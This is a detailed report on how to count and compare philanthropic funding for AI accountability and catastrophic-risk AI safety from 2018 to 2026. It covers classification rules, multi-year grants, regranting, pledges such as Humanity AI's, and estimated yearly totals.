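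Some funders also support causes beyond those they are known for. Macroscopic Ventures, usually known as an AI safety funder, gives to animal welfare and to what Manifund calls "reason & democracy". Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 giving at $409 million, which matches the combined total of its AI fund ($324.3 million) and its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund ($85.0 million). The second fund's name covers catastrophes of every kind, so up to about a fifth of the $409 million may not be for AI.

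### Language models

Language models can read every description in a large database and apply written instructions, which makes them more flexible than keyword searches. Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, tested how well this works on US tax records of grants to colleges and universities. The records contained 121,070 different descriptions, covering $126.4 billion in grants from tax years 2020 to 2024. The task was to find out how much of the money was for research.

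Three language models and a simpler rule-based program classified all the grant descriptions, and their estimates of total research funding ranged from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. The language models gave different labels to 20% of the descriptions, which accounted for 11% of the money. Three people followed the same written instructions to label a sample of 651 descriptions, and they agreed on whether the grant was for research in 77% of cases. Using one person's labels instead of another's could change the estimated total by $3.93 billion, more than the $2.5 billion range across the programs.

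The models also tended to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. All three disagreed with the final human answer on 3.8% of the sampled descriptions, compared with an expected 0.2% if their errors had been independent. Some decisions also matter far more than others because many grants have identical descriptions. For example, grants described only as "Education" totaled $13.9 billion.

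Koomullil used the human-read sample to correct the machine estimates, which brought eight totals that had been up to $2.5 billion apart to within $0.4 billion of one another. The corrected totals still depend on the human answers. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data* (2026) reports more encouraging results on accuracy, with the best models matching the answers of two expert coders 87–93% of the time. But those models were reading transcripts, which contain much more information than a line on a tax return.

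Neither test involved AI governance. A model sorting AI grants would probably give too much weight to words such as "ethical" and "responsible". For example, McGovern gave Recidiviz $850,000 to expand "ethical AI tooling" in state corrections systems, but that grant is mainly for using AI. Vague descriptions are as much a problem for a model as for Candid's staff, but the model may guess.

### AI as a tool or as a subject

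Excluding AI-for-good grants depends on Campos and Schiff's distinction between AI as a tool and AI as a subject. Their examples of AI as a tool include using it to restore forests, read medical images and decide who gets housing services first. When AI is the subject, the grantee works on its effects on people, such as discrimination, surveillance and job losses. Campos and Schiff think "AI for good" may be the most prominent form of AI in philanthropy, so an estimate that ignores the distinction could consist mostly of grants that use AI as a tool.

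A good check is whether the project would still make sense without AI. McGovern gave Digital Green $600,000 for an AI-powered advice service for small farmers. Digital Green could give the same advice by radio, so AI is a tool. Amnesty's campaigning on AI would have no purpose without AI, so AI is the subject. The answer can change from one year to the next for the same grantee. Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024) lists $400,000 to the ACLU Foundation, a civil liberties group, for litigation and advocacy "using AI and data analytics", which makes AI a tool. The 2025 grant to the same group, $500,000 for AI policy analysis and testing for online discrimination, was mostly about AI as a subject.

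The 2025 list is a good test because it includes so much of both. The foundation announced $75.8 million of "charitable spend" across 149 grants, but the amounts on the list add up to $63.4 million. (This total and the ones below were calculated for this comparison.) The cost of the foundation's technical staff, who advise nonprofits, might explain some of the $12.4 million difference, but the announcement gives no breakdown.

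On a strict reading, 17 of the 149 grants fund accountability work. These 17 total $6.5 million and include the 2025 grants to Amnesty and the ACLU, $500,000 for the Center for Democracy & Technology's AI Governance Lab, and $250,000 for TechTonic Justice, which helps low-income communities influence decisions about AI. Two of the 17 are for child safety. Common Sense Media received $500,000 to assess and improve AI products that young people use, and Thorn received $400,000 for safeguards against AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

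Another ten grants, worth $5.3 million, support journalism about AI, public understanding, or advice and forums for policymakers. The largest is $1.25 million to the Aspen Institute for public understanding and policy discussion. These ten grants bring the total to $11.8 million. A further 21 grants, worth $7.4 million, teach people about AI or prepare them to work with it. AI literacy is debatable as accountability work, because someone who understands AI may be better able to question it, but many of these courses are also meant to help people get jobs. Including them raises the total to $19.2 million.

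The accountability share of the listed grants is therefore about 10% on the strict reading, 19% with public debate included, and 30% with AI literacy as well. The other 70% mostly pays for AI and data tools, such as a system to forecast stocks of HIV medicines. Another reader would move a few grants between these categories, but no plausible reading brings the accountability total close to $75.8 million. One grant that could move is the $400,000 for the Institute for Security and Technology to evaluate and reduce "potential risks" from large language models. The strict total includes it as accountability work, but the kind of risk is unclear, and a catastrophic-risk funder could have written the same description.

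### Grants that are hard to place

General operating support is the most common problem. Suppose a civil rights group spends $10 million a year, $1 million of it on AI, and receives a general grant of $2 million. A researcher could count none of the grant, all of it, or a tenth. Counting a tenth seems fairest, but outsiders rarely know how much a group spends on each issue. In 2023, the MacArthur Foundation gave Harvard's Berkman Klein Center $2.65 million over five years. The centre has worked on AI ethics for years, but its mission is to understand cyberspace in general, and it also runs a law clinic and a fellowship programme.

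A strict rule will understate accountability funding more than catastrophic-risk funding. Catastrophic-risk funders often support organisations that work on little else, such as BlueDot Impact, so their general support is easy to count, whereas mainstream foundations often support organisations for which AI is one issue among many.

The largest grant that is hard to classify is the $55 million over five years that Open Philanthropy committed in 2019 to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET studies how AI and other new technologies affect national and international security, and a lot of its policy research has little to do with human extinction. But the funder was worried about catastrophic risk and wanted governments to understand advanced AI. The grant is equal to 43% of the $128 million that Herzog and colleagues found in Open Philanthropy's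 AI-risk focus area by early 2021, so leaving it out would greatly lower the totals for the early years.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring leading scientists together to reduce risks from AI, and are part of the effort to prevent catastrophe. A count by funder records Packard's grants for the dialogues as accountability work, because Packard is a mainstream foundation. Packard gave $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, which is too little to affect the comparison much. The error would matter more if mainstream foundations started to make large grants of this kind.

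Catastrophic-risk funders also support work on AI accountability. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, recommended a grant to Cornell's responsible-AI laboratory. Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Mellon University* records a $266,805 gift in May 2024 for a database of how people use large language models. Open Philanthropy filed it under risks from advanced AI, but the database could be just as useful to someone studying AI's effects on jobs.

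The same question would arise if one of these funders paid for work on child safety or labour. The funder might care about the issue itself, or it might hope that a law protecting children would make it easier to regulate AI companies later. Outsiders usually can't tell which. Campos and Schiff list privacy, job losses and independent auditing among the concerns that both communities may share, so a grant's topic alone doesn't show which category it belongs in. The simplest rule is to go by the stated purpose, so that a grant to protect children from chatbots counts as accountability work, whoever pays for it.

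### Three counting rules

No single rule handles all these cases well, so the estimates use three.

The narrow rule counts grants to study, challenge or prevent harm from AI, to shape the rules for AI, or to train people for that work. General support counts only if the grantee does almost nothing else.

The middle rule adds grants for journalism, public understanding and policy discussion about AI's effects. It also counts general support and money to start a new organisation in full if most of the grantee's work is on AI policy or safety.

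The broad rule also counts other grants about AI, including those for AI literacy and studies of how people use AI. It counts the full amount of general support for any organisation with an established AI programme. All three rules exclude grants for work that only uses AI as a tool.

A grant counts as accountability or catastrophic risk based on its stated purpose. If the purpose doesn't make the category clear, the grant is classified by the funder's programme and known aims. When a funder publishes only a total for a whole programme, that total counts under the narrow or middle rule if the programme's purpose would qualify, and otherwise only under the broad rule.

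The table applies the rules to eleven real grants. The amounts are full commitments, some covering several years, except for Cornell's, which is a recommendation. The last column shows the result of ignoring a grant's purpose and going only by the type of funder.

| Funder and grant | Amount | Narrow | Middle | Broad | By funder alone |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation to Amnesty International, AI campaigning | $750,000 | Accountability | Accountability | Accountability | Accountability |
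| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation to the Aspen Institute, public understanding of AI | $1,250,000 | Not counted | Accountability | Accountability | Accountability |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation to Quill.org, AI literacy lessons | $400,000 | Not counted | Not counted | Accountability | Accountability |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation to Digital Green, farm advice | $600,000 | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Accountability |
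| MacArthur Foundation to the Berkman Klein Center, broad support | $2,650,000 | Not counted | Not counted | Accountability | Accountability |
| Gates Foundation to Partnership on AI, adoption index | $114,000 | Not counted | Not counted | Accountability | Accountability |
| Packard Foundation to the Safe AI Forum, 2025 dialogues | $300,000 | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Accountability |
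| Survival and Flourishing Fund to Cornell, responsible-AI laboratory | $170,000 | Accountability | Accountability | Accountability | Catastrophic risk |
| Open Philanthropy to Georgetown, launch of CSET | $55,000,000 | Not counted | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Open Philanthropy to Carnegie Mellon, database of language-model uses | $266,805 | Not counted | Not counted | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
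| Coefficient Giving to BlueDot Impact, general support | $25,600,000 | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |

Coding grants by funder measures how much a group of donors spends on anything to do with AI, while coding by purpose measures how much money goes to a kind of work, whoever pays for it. The comparison here needs both because it covers what each group of funders gives for its own kind of work. Packard's grants for the dialogues and the Cornell recommendation therefore belong in neither group's total, and it is fairest to list such grants separately.

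The two methods should give fairly similar totals for the specialist catastrophic-risk funders, apart from a few large cases such as CSET, but they can give very different totals for a mainstream foundation. Counting McGovern by funder gives $63.4 million for 2025, or $75.8 million using the announced figure, compared with $6.5 million under the narrow rule and $19.2 million under the broad one. Comparing the two groups' headline totals would therefore exaggerate accountability funding, perhaps by several times for a funder like McGovern.

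## Turning pledges and multi-year grants into annual sums

After deciding which grants count, a researcher must assign the money to years, using either the commitment (the full sum the funder approved) or the disbursements (what the funder pays out each year).

### Two ways to date a grant

The simpler method is to book the whole commitment in the year of approval. The other is to spread it evenly over the grant's term:

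annual amount = commitment ÷ number of years

Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a grant of $11,955,246 over five years, awarded in January 2021. The centre, known as CHAI, does research and trains students on risks from advanced AI. Counting the whole grant in the year it was awarded puts $12.0 million in 2021 and nothing in the next four years. Spreading it evenly over the five years gives about $2.4 million a year from 2021 to 2025.

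That grant was a renewal. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* records $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre, or $1.1 million a year. If each grant is counted in full in the year it was awarded, CHAI appears to receive two large gifts five years apart and no support in between, whereas spreading each grant over its term shows steady support that roughly doubles in 2021.

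In September 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a much larger grant, a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. Spread evenly, that is about $22.7 million a year. The table combines the three grants and counts the year each was approved as its first full year.

| Year | Booked in the year of approval | Spread over the term |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2018 to 2020 | $0 each year | $1.1 million each year |
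| 2021 | $12.0 million | $2.4 million |
| 2022 to 2025 | $0 each year | $2.4 million each year |
| 2026 | $68.0 million | $22.7 million |
| 2027 and 2028 | $0 each year | $22.7 million each year |

The method also changes the total for 2018 to 2026. It is $80.0 million in the booked column and $38.0 million in the spread column, mainly because spreading assigns two thirds of Epoch's money to 2027 and 2028.

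Spreading a multi-year grant evenly over its term can give more than one annual figure. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22,732,096 from Coefficient in October 2026, almost exactly a third of the three-year, $68 million grant, so Epoch has probably received the first of three equal instalments. If the term began that month, only three of its 36 months fall in 2026, and spreading the grant by month gives $5.7 million for the year. The 2026 figure for this grant could therefore be $68 million, $22.7 million or $5.7 million.

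The apparent growth in Epoch's funding varies just as much. Its list shows $8.6 million from Coefficient in 2025 and $3.3 million plus the renewal in 2026. Coefficient's support rose about eightfold in a year if the renewal is booked in full, but about threefold if only the October instalment is counted. Coefficient says Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, so the lower figure is the better guide to how fast Epoch is growing.

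Press reports can mix annual sums with multi-year totals. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes Redwood Research as running on a $36 million grant, whereas Coefficient's figure was more than $70 million over two years. The $36 million is probably one year's share.

When a funder is growing quickly, spreading each grant over its term gives a much lower annual total than booking the full amount in the year the funder decided to give it. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. If every one of those grants ran for three years, the spread total for 2026 would be about $506 million, half the booked total. The spread total is closer to what grantees have available to spend in a given year.

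Booked totals can also rise because a funder has moved its giving forward. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) gives the example of Coefficient's support for charities that GiveWell recommends, which rose from a planned $175 million for 2026 to $1 billion. The announcement it quotes called this "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". Those charities do not work on AI, but Coefficient also cites timing as a reason for its larger AI grants. It thinks money now is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. So it would be a mistake to extend the 2026 growth rate into later years.

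Spreading requires the length of the grant, which many records leave out, and assumes equal payments. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* offers grants of up to three years, paid at the start where feasible. If a three-year grant of $900,000 were paid that way, the funder would disburse all $900,000 in the first year, but spreading would show $300,000. Booking is simpler, but funders sometimes revise old entries. Open Philanthropy updated the amount of the CHAI grant in April 2024, and any money it added then is still dated January 2021.

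The yearly estimates here count each grant in full in the year it was approved, because most public lists give an award date and an amount. Where a few long grants make up most of a year's total, the report should also give the total with grants spread over their terms. Coalition pledges need different treatment, since a promise to spend $500 million over five years is not yet a grant to anyone. Using one method for accountability grants and the other for catastrophic-risk grants would distort the comparison, especially in 2026, when catastrophic-risk commitments were growing fast.

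### The $200 million announced in 2023

On 1 November 2023, ten foundations announced an AI initiative alongside a speech by US Vice President Kamala Harris. Reports usually cite $200 million, which is easy to mistake for the size of a new fund.

The foundations' own wording was vaguer. The announcement on the Ford Foundation's website says they "are collectively contributing more than $200 million" to efforts to reduce AI's harms and promote its responsible use. It doesn't say when the contributions began, how many years they would run, or how much each foundation is contributing. It says the actions it lists "illustrate some of the ongoing work" and build on "years of investment". The foundations' promises for the future were to coordinate, align their grantmaking and meet in the new year to take stock.

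The news site Devex reported the figure in two incompatible ways. *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* (Beasley, 2023) begins by saying that the coalition "will invest at least $200 million", but later says that the foundations had invested $200 million so far and had not said how much more they would invest. The second version fits the announcement better, because the announcement refers to ongoing work and past investment. "Contributing" could still cover instalments due on grants the foundations had already approved, so some of the money may not have left their accounts by November 2023.

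Without a term, nobody can turn the $200 million into an annual sum. Over three years it would be $67 million a year, and over six years $33 million. Counting it all in 2023 would be the worst choice, because it would show a spike in funding in a year when the foundations may have done little more than add up earlier grants.

The total also covers more than accountability work. One of the initiative's five aims was to use AI for "breakthroughs to improve quality of life", which could include AI-for-good grants. The $200 million is still a useful rough check on a grant-by-grant count. A researcher who found only $40 million of AI grants from these ten foundations up to 2023 would probably have missed a lot of funding or used a much narrower definition.

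That check requires the right ten names. Ford's list includes the Wallace Global Fund, but Devex's has the Wallace Foundation, a different organisation. Ford told Devex that it mostly gives its AI grantees general operating support over several years, so its grants will look uneven from year to year if each is booked in full in the year it is awarded.

### Humanity AI's $500 million

Humanity AI's October 2025 announcement was more definite, pledging $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year if spread evenly. Six of its ten founding members (Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Omidyar Network, Mozilla and Kapor) had also been part of the 2023 announcement. Adding the two totals to get $700 million would combine what may be mostly past grants with a pledge of future ones.

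Only part of the $500 million goes through the pooled fund, and the announcements don't give the pool's size or each member's pledge. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that members must make grants in at least one of the five priority areas, so a foundation could take part while funding only education or the arts.

It is also unclear how much of the money is new. In its announcement of the coalition's launch, the MacArthur Foundation promised "new investments" across the members' own grantmaking portfolios. This could mean that the foundations would make further grants, as they do every year, or that they would spend more on AI than they had planned. Only the second would add money to the field. To tell which was meant, a researcher would need to know what each member spent on AI before October 2025, and the coalition's announcements don't include those figures.

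Some of the pledged money is probably additional to what the members already gave. Mellon and Doris Duke are new to the subject, and MacArthur was hiring a director for a new programme on AI, the economy and work. But several early grants went to organisations that members already funded, such as Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. If the ten members had already been giving $60 million a year for this work, a pledge of $100 million a year would add $40 million. Counting the full $100 million on top of their existing grants would then overstate the total by $60 million.

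The first pooled grants came in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* has a misleading title, because only $8 million of the $18 million went to grantees at that point. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, the Council on Foreign Relations and TechEquity. A further $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society that will bring communities together in libraries to discuss AI. (The release counts twelve grantees. The twelfth is probably the project's partner, the Digital Public Library of America.)

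The other $10 million was for an open call that opened on 10 September, months after the release, which is dated 12 May in the Mellon Foundation's copy (2026). Humanity AI set an application deadline of 21 October, so none of that money could have reached grantees by then. Counting the full $18 million as grants made in May would more than double the real figure.

The coalition's staffing may explain some of the delay. Omidyar Network announced the first executive director on 29 July, nine months after the launch, in *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026). In the same release, Omidyar Network's chief executive, Michele Jawando, described Humanity AI as moving "from commitment to action".

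Members' own grants are harder to follow. The MacArthur Foundation announced $10 million in grants aligned with the initiative. The eight grants it names add up to the full amount and include $2 million each for the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics. Fast Company's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* reported plans to fund the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Berkeley Labor Center. Neither was among the pooled fund's first grantees, so if they have received money, it probably came from individual members.

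The pooled grants and MacArthur's total $18 million, less than 4% of the pledge. (This total was calculated for this comparison and matches May's headline figure only by coincidence.) Paying out the pledge evenly from mid-October 2025 would have required about $120 million by the end of 2026, over six times that total.

The coalition may still be keeping its promise. The other nine members may have made large grants that they count towards the $500 million without saying so, and new funds often spend slowly at first. For October 2025 to the end of 2026, the pledge implies $120 million, and the documented $18 million is best treated as a minimum. Adding either figure to a count of the members' own AI grants would count most of the same money twice.

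### Money that passes through two funders

Grants made through the pooled fund can also be counted twice. When Ford pays into the pool, its records can show a grant to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors. When the pool then pays AI Now, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors also has a grant to report. A researcher who adds the two grants together counts the same money twice.

Regranting, in which one funder gives money to another that then makes its own grants, is common in catastrophic-risk philanthropy. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which mostly makes small grants to individuals and young projects, is part of EA Funds, a group of funds for donors in the effective altruism movement. It got about 45% of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Adding all of Open Philanthropy's grants to all of the LTFF's would therefore count a large part of the LTFF's budget twice.

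The correction is to subtract any money that one funder in the count gave to another to pass on:

corrected total = all grants − money passed between counted funders for regranting

A grant listed on the Good Ventures website shows how regranting can lead to double counting. Open Philanthropy recommended $3.15 million for EA Funds, of which $150,000 was for operating expenses and $3 million was for regranting by the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the EA Infrastructure Fund. Once the two funds had granted the full $3 million, adding their grants to the original one would give $6.15 million. Subtracting the regranted $3 million leaves $3.15 million, the amount the donor gave. The $150,000 is not subtracted because EA Funds spent it rather than passing it on.

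It is usually best to remove the transfer and keep the smaller grants, because their descriptions show what the money was for. Those descriptions matter here because only about two thirds of the LTFF's 2023 grants were for AI safety. The EA Infrastructure Fund mainly supports the effective altruism community, and many of its grants would not count.

Several other Good Ventures transfers need the same treatment. *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* records $7,783,000 over two years from February 2022. *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (May 2023)* adds $3,370,000, and *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (December 2023)* adds $5,026,513. With the $3,150,000 award, the total is $19.3 million. Subtracting all of this from an AI total would remove too much, because it includes operating expenses and money for the EA Infrastructure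 Fund, and the records don't show the LTFF's share of each award.

A researcher should also check that the total included the transfers before subtracting them. Open Philanthropy filed these awards under growing the effective altruism community or the community working on the long-run future, not under risks from advanced AI, so a count based only on its AI programme would already leave them out. Subtracting them from that count would understate catastrophic-risk funding.

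Matching offers can also lead to double counting. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered to match small donors' gifts to the LTFF two to one, up to $3.5 million, and *EA Funds organisational update* reported in December that the match had been filled. The award of $5,026,513 dates from the same month and may include some of the matching money, so listing the match as a separate gift could count that money twice.

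This correction is much narrower than Candid's rule, which could exclude Coefficient's entire $25.6 million grant to BlueDot Impact. Even if Coefficient's money funded all of BlueDot's own grants, the correction would remove only $9.15 million and keep the rest, which pays for BlueDot's training work.

When money is regranted, the transfer and the final grants can also fall in different years. The February 2022 award covered two years, so some of the money may have reached projects in 2023 or 2024. Leaving the transfer out of the count assigns each dollar to the year the second funder granted it. The total over several years stays the same if the second funder eventually grants all of the money.

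### Large gifts and company shares

In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation valued at $665 million. That is more than five times the $128 million that Herzog and colleagues found in Open Philanthropy's AI-risk programme up to early 2021. Counting the donation as a grant would make 2021 look like the highest year for catastrophic-risk giving before the surge of 2026.

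The estimates leave out the 2021 gift and count the grants the institute makes from it. There is a case for including the gift, since it went to an organisation that works on risks from advanced AI. But the institute is also a funder, and it can pay out such a large sum over many years. Counting the whole gift in 2021 would put many years of future work into one year, and counting the institute's later grants as well would count the same money twice.

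A gift in cryptocurrency can still count. An anonymous donor gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $15.6 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, and that gift counts because the institute mainly spends money on its own research. The value of donated cryptocurrency or shares can change a lot between the day of the donation and the day the recipient sells, so researchers should state which value they use in an estimate.

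The totals also exclude investments, even in companies that make AI safer. Omidyar Network has committed about $1.2 billion since it began, apart from its for-profit investments, and that sum covers all its causes, including AI.

The same rule applies to Coefficient Giving and the donors it advises. If one of them buys shares in an AI company, neither the purchase nor any later rise in the shares' value counts. Money from selling the shares counts only when it goes out as a grant. This could soon matter a great deal because, according to Stan, the next wave of AI safety funding depends on two AI companies going public.

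*Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in October it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approved. Investors had valued the company at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, so the stake would be worth roughly $50 billion, a hundred times Humanity AI's whole pledge. But the fund is an entity within the company, and Anthropic had said little about what it would support, except that it would not pay for lobbying or political giving. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but found it hard to discuss "because it's all so abstract". The commitment adds nothing to either group's grants for 2026.

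## What catastrophic-risk funders spent, 2018 to 2026

Catastrophic-risk funders gave about $40 million a year in 2018 and 2019, and more than $500 million in 2025. They plan to give between $1.3 billion and $1.6 billion in 2026. The totals in the table were calculated for this comparison from several sources. They exclude the OpenAI Foundation, whose money comes from an AI company.

| Year | Grants | What the figure rests on |
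|---|---:|---|
| 2018 | about $40 million | Three-year average of Open Philanthropy's grants, plus a guess for other donors |
| 2019 | about $40 million | The same average |
| 2020 | $15–40 million | Subtraction from multi-year totals; very weak |
| 2021 | about $110 million | Subtraction, plus two large cryptocurrency gifts |
| 2022 | $90–120 million | Subtraction, without and with the FTX Future Fund |
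| 2023 | about $80 million | Outside count of public grant databases; probably too low |
| 2024 | $210–240 million | Coefficient Giving's own total, plus other funders |
| 2025 | $510–570 million | The same, with some estimates for other funders |
| 2026 | $1.3–1.6 billion | Forecasts and plans, some of them guesses |

The figures through 2023 are outsiders' counts from public lists, while those from 2024 on are Coefficient's own totals. Much of the jump between 2023 and 2024 comes from this change in source. The growth after 2024 is much better documented.

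### The early years

The best-known early estimate comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people in the effective altruism movement. Its *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) put funding for "potential risks from AI" at $40 million in 2019, about a tenth of the $416 million the movement spent on all causes and slightly less than it spent on biosecurity.

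The author averaged Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019, because its large multi-year grants made any single year misleading. For other donors to long-term causes and movement-building, the author roughly tallied the medium-sized donors they knew of, guessed a total of $30 million a year, and divided it among causes based on their impressions. The author left out donors who did not give explicitly as effective altruists, called the results "extremely rough estimates", and had not checked them with the funders.

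The average starts in 2017, so the table uses it for both 2018 and 2019. Actual giving was very uneven. Open Philanthropy's $55 million grant to launch CSET in 2019 was larger than the $40 million estimate for that year. If the average includes that grant, it accounts for about $18 million of the $40 million.

McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites another estimate, by the Centre for Effective Altruism, which put all AI safety spending in 2017 at only about $9 million. Spending may well have grown after that, but 2017 is also one of the three years in the $40 million average, so some of the gap must come from differences in method.

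The range for 2020 comes from subtraction. Herzog and colleagues found $128 million in grants from Open Philanthropy's AI-risk programme up to early 2021. If Open Philanthropy supplied $30–35 million of the $40 million a year from 2017 to 2019, it gave $90–105 million over those three years. That leaves $23–38 million for all the other years, including $5.6 million in 2016 to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Open Philanthropy therefore gave at most $17–32 million in 2020, and other funders probably added about $7 million.

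### A count from grant databases

McAleese instead counted individual grants in the databases of Open Philanthropy and several smaller funds. The count covers research to reduce risks from advanced AI, including existential risks. It excludes nearer-term concerns such as fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs, so its scope is close to the definition of catastrophic-risk philanthropy used here. To avoid double counting, McAleese removed Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF).

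By this count, Open Philanthropy had given $336 million to AI safety, about 12% of its giving to all causes. In 2023, it gave $46 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave about $4.3 million, for a total of roughly $80 million.

That figure is probably too low for the full year. It leaves out smaller funders and individual donors, and Open Philanthropy's public list generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures. McAleese also estimated that companies spent about $32 million a year on their own safety teams, which the series excludes because it isn't philanthropy.

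The same count implies that Open Philanthropy spent roughly $81 million a year on AI risk in 2021 and 2022. This assumes that the $336 million runs to the end of 2023. Subtracting the $128 million that Herzog and colleagues found by early 2021 and the $46 million for 2023 leaves $162 million for the two years. The two counts may have defined AI risk slightly differently.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $23 million to AI safety from 2019 to 2022, or roughly $6 million a year, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $1 million a year. In 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also received the anonymous $15.6 million gift and another $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Together these bring the 2021 total to about $110 million.

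### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, which drew on the fortune behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and briefly became one of the largest donors in the field. It had given about $20 million to AI safety projects by June, and McAleese estimates that the total reached about $32 million by August. One of the largest grants was $5 million to the research organisation Ought for Elicit, its AI research assistant. Another $1.5 million went to alignment theory at Cornell University.

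FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund closed the same month, nine months after it began. Many recipients had to return money received after 11 August, so the estimate stops at the start of August. Even the $32 million may be too high, because some earlier grants might never have been paid in full. The 2022 total is about $88 million without the fund and about $120 million with all $32 million, which would make the fund's share about a quarter.

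Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, withdrew an initial conclusion that effective altruism funding for all causes had fallen steadily since 2022. The collapse had made the whole field appear to be shrinking, and the analysis, which was based on public lists, had missed some funders. Readers supplied data for those funders, which Jacco added. One reader also pointed out that Open Philanthropy's list might lack as much as half of its 2025 grants for global catastrophic risks.

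### Why the figures for 2024 disagree

Estimates of Open Philanthropy's AI giving in 2024 range from $28 million to $168 million, and none of them is simply wrong.

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a forum post, gives the lowest figure, $28 million. It is based on a few hours' work with the public database before the year was over. The post counts only grants filed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", excludes those for policy, and sorts the rest mostly by their titles. Evaluations and benchmarks, which are tests of what AI systems can do, account for 68% of the total.

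Open Philanthropy's own figure for the same kind of work was higher. In its review of the year, it reported committing roughly $50 million to technical safety research. Coefficient Giving later gave the figure as $46 million. (McAleese's $46 million for 2023 is a separate figure, for a different year and counted by a different method.) An incomplete year and missing database entries probably explain most of the gap between $28 million and $46 million.

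The rest of the difference is mainly due to scope. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving put its combined 2024 commitments to technical safety, security and field-building at $168 million. Technical research was therefore 27% of the total, and the other $122 million was for security and field-building. Open Philanthropy ran much of its field-building through a separate programme on global catastrophic risks, so a search of the AI programme alone would miss that funding.

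The public list also left out most grants that Open Philanthropy recommended to other donors. Open Philanthropy said it omitted these grants to avoid taking undue credit, and that these donors supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024, across all causes.

The $168 million may not be all of Coefficient's AI giving either. It isn't clear whether the description "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" covers grants for AI policy and governance. If it doesn't, each total from 2024 to 2026 is too low.

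Among the other funders, Manifund reports that SFF gave $41 million in 2024 and that the LTFF gives $5–6 million a year, about two thirds of it for AI safety. Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, more than double its 2024 figure, so it gave less than $30 million in 2024. The 2024 total is about $210 million without Longview and $240 million with it.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That ratio implies $450–750 million for AI safety, two or three times the total here. Coefficient may know of donors who do not publish their giving, but the article was an appeal for more funders and did not itemize the giving behind its ratio. On the documented figures, climate philanthropy was roughly 40 to 60 times as large.

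The series probably greatly overstates the rise from 2023 to 2024, because Open Philanthropy published no 2023 figure that covered security and field-building. The forum post counted $43 million of non-policy grants in 2023, excluding evaluations, while Coefficient's technical total for 2024 was $46 million, including evaluations. Technical funding therefore barely grew, if at all.

### Adding up 2025 and 2026

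Manifund's November 2026 bulletin lists the main funders' giving for 2025 and expected giving for 2026. The rows add up to $566 million for 2025 and $1,852 million for 2026. These totals need a few corrections before they can go into the series.

Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient, $409 million, includes the fund for catastrophic risks of every kind. Coefficient's own figure of $351 million is a better measure of AI funding, so the table below uses it. Manifund's rows also leave out the $7 million in grants that the Future of Life Institute made in 2025, which needs to be added.

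For 2026, three overlaps can be measured. BlueDot Impact's expected $11 million in small grants comes partly from Coefficient. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which a former BlackRock portfolio manager founded in 2023, had made $2.8 million of its grants through Manifund by November. The LTFF, which closed in August, is passing up to $2.8 million to Lightcone Commons. Removing all three, along with SFF's small downward revision, takes off $18 million, or 1% of the total. (Taking out all of BlueDot's grants removes slightly too much, since BlueDot has other donors.)

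The guesses affect the totals far more than the overlaps do. The table gives two figures for 2026. The high figure counts every planned amount in full, and the low figure replaces each guess with the most recent amount that has some evidence behind it.

| Funder, $ millions | 2025 | 2026 low | 2026 high | Basis for the 2026 figures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Its own forecast |
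| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 60 | 200 | Guess, from a target since taken down |
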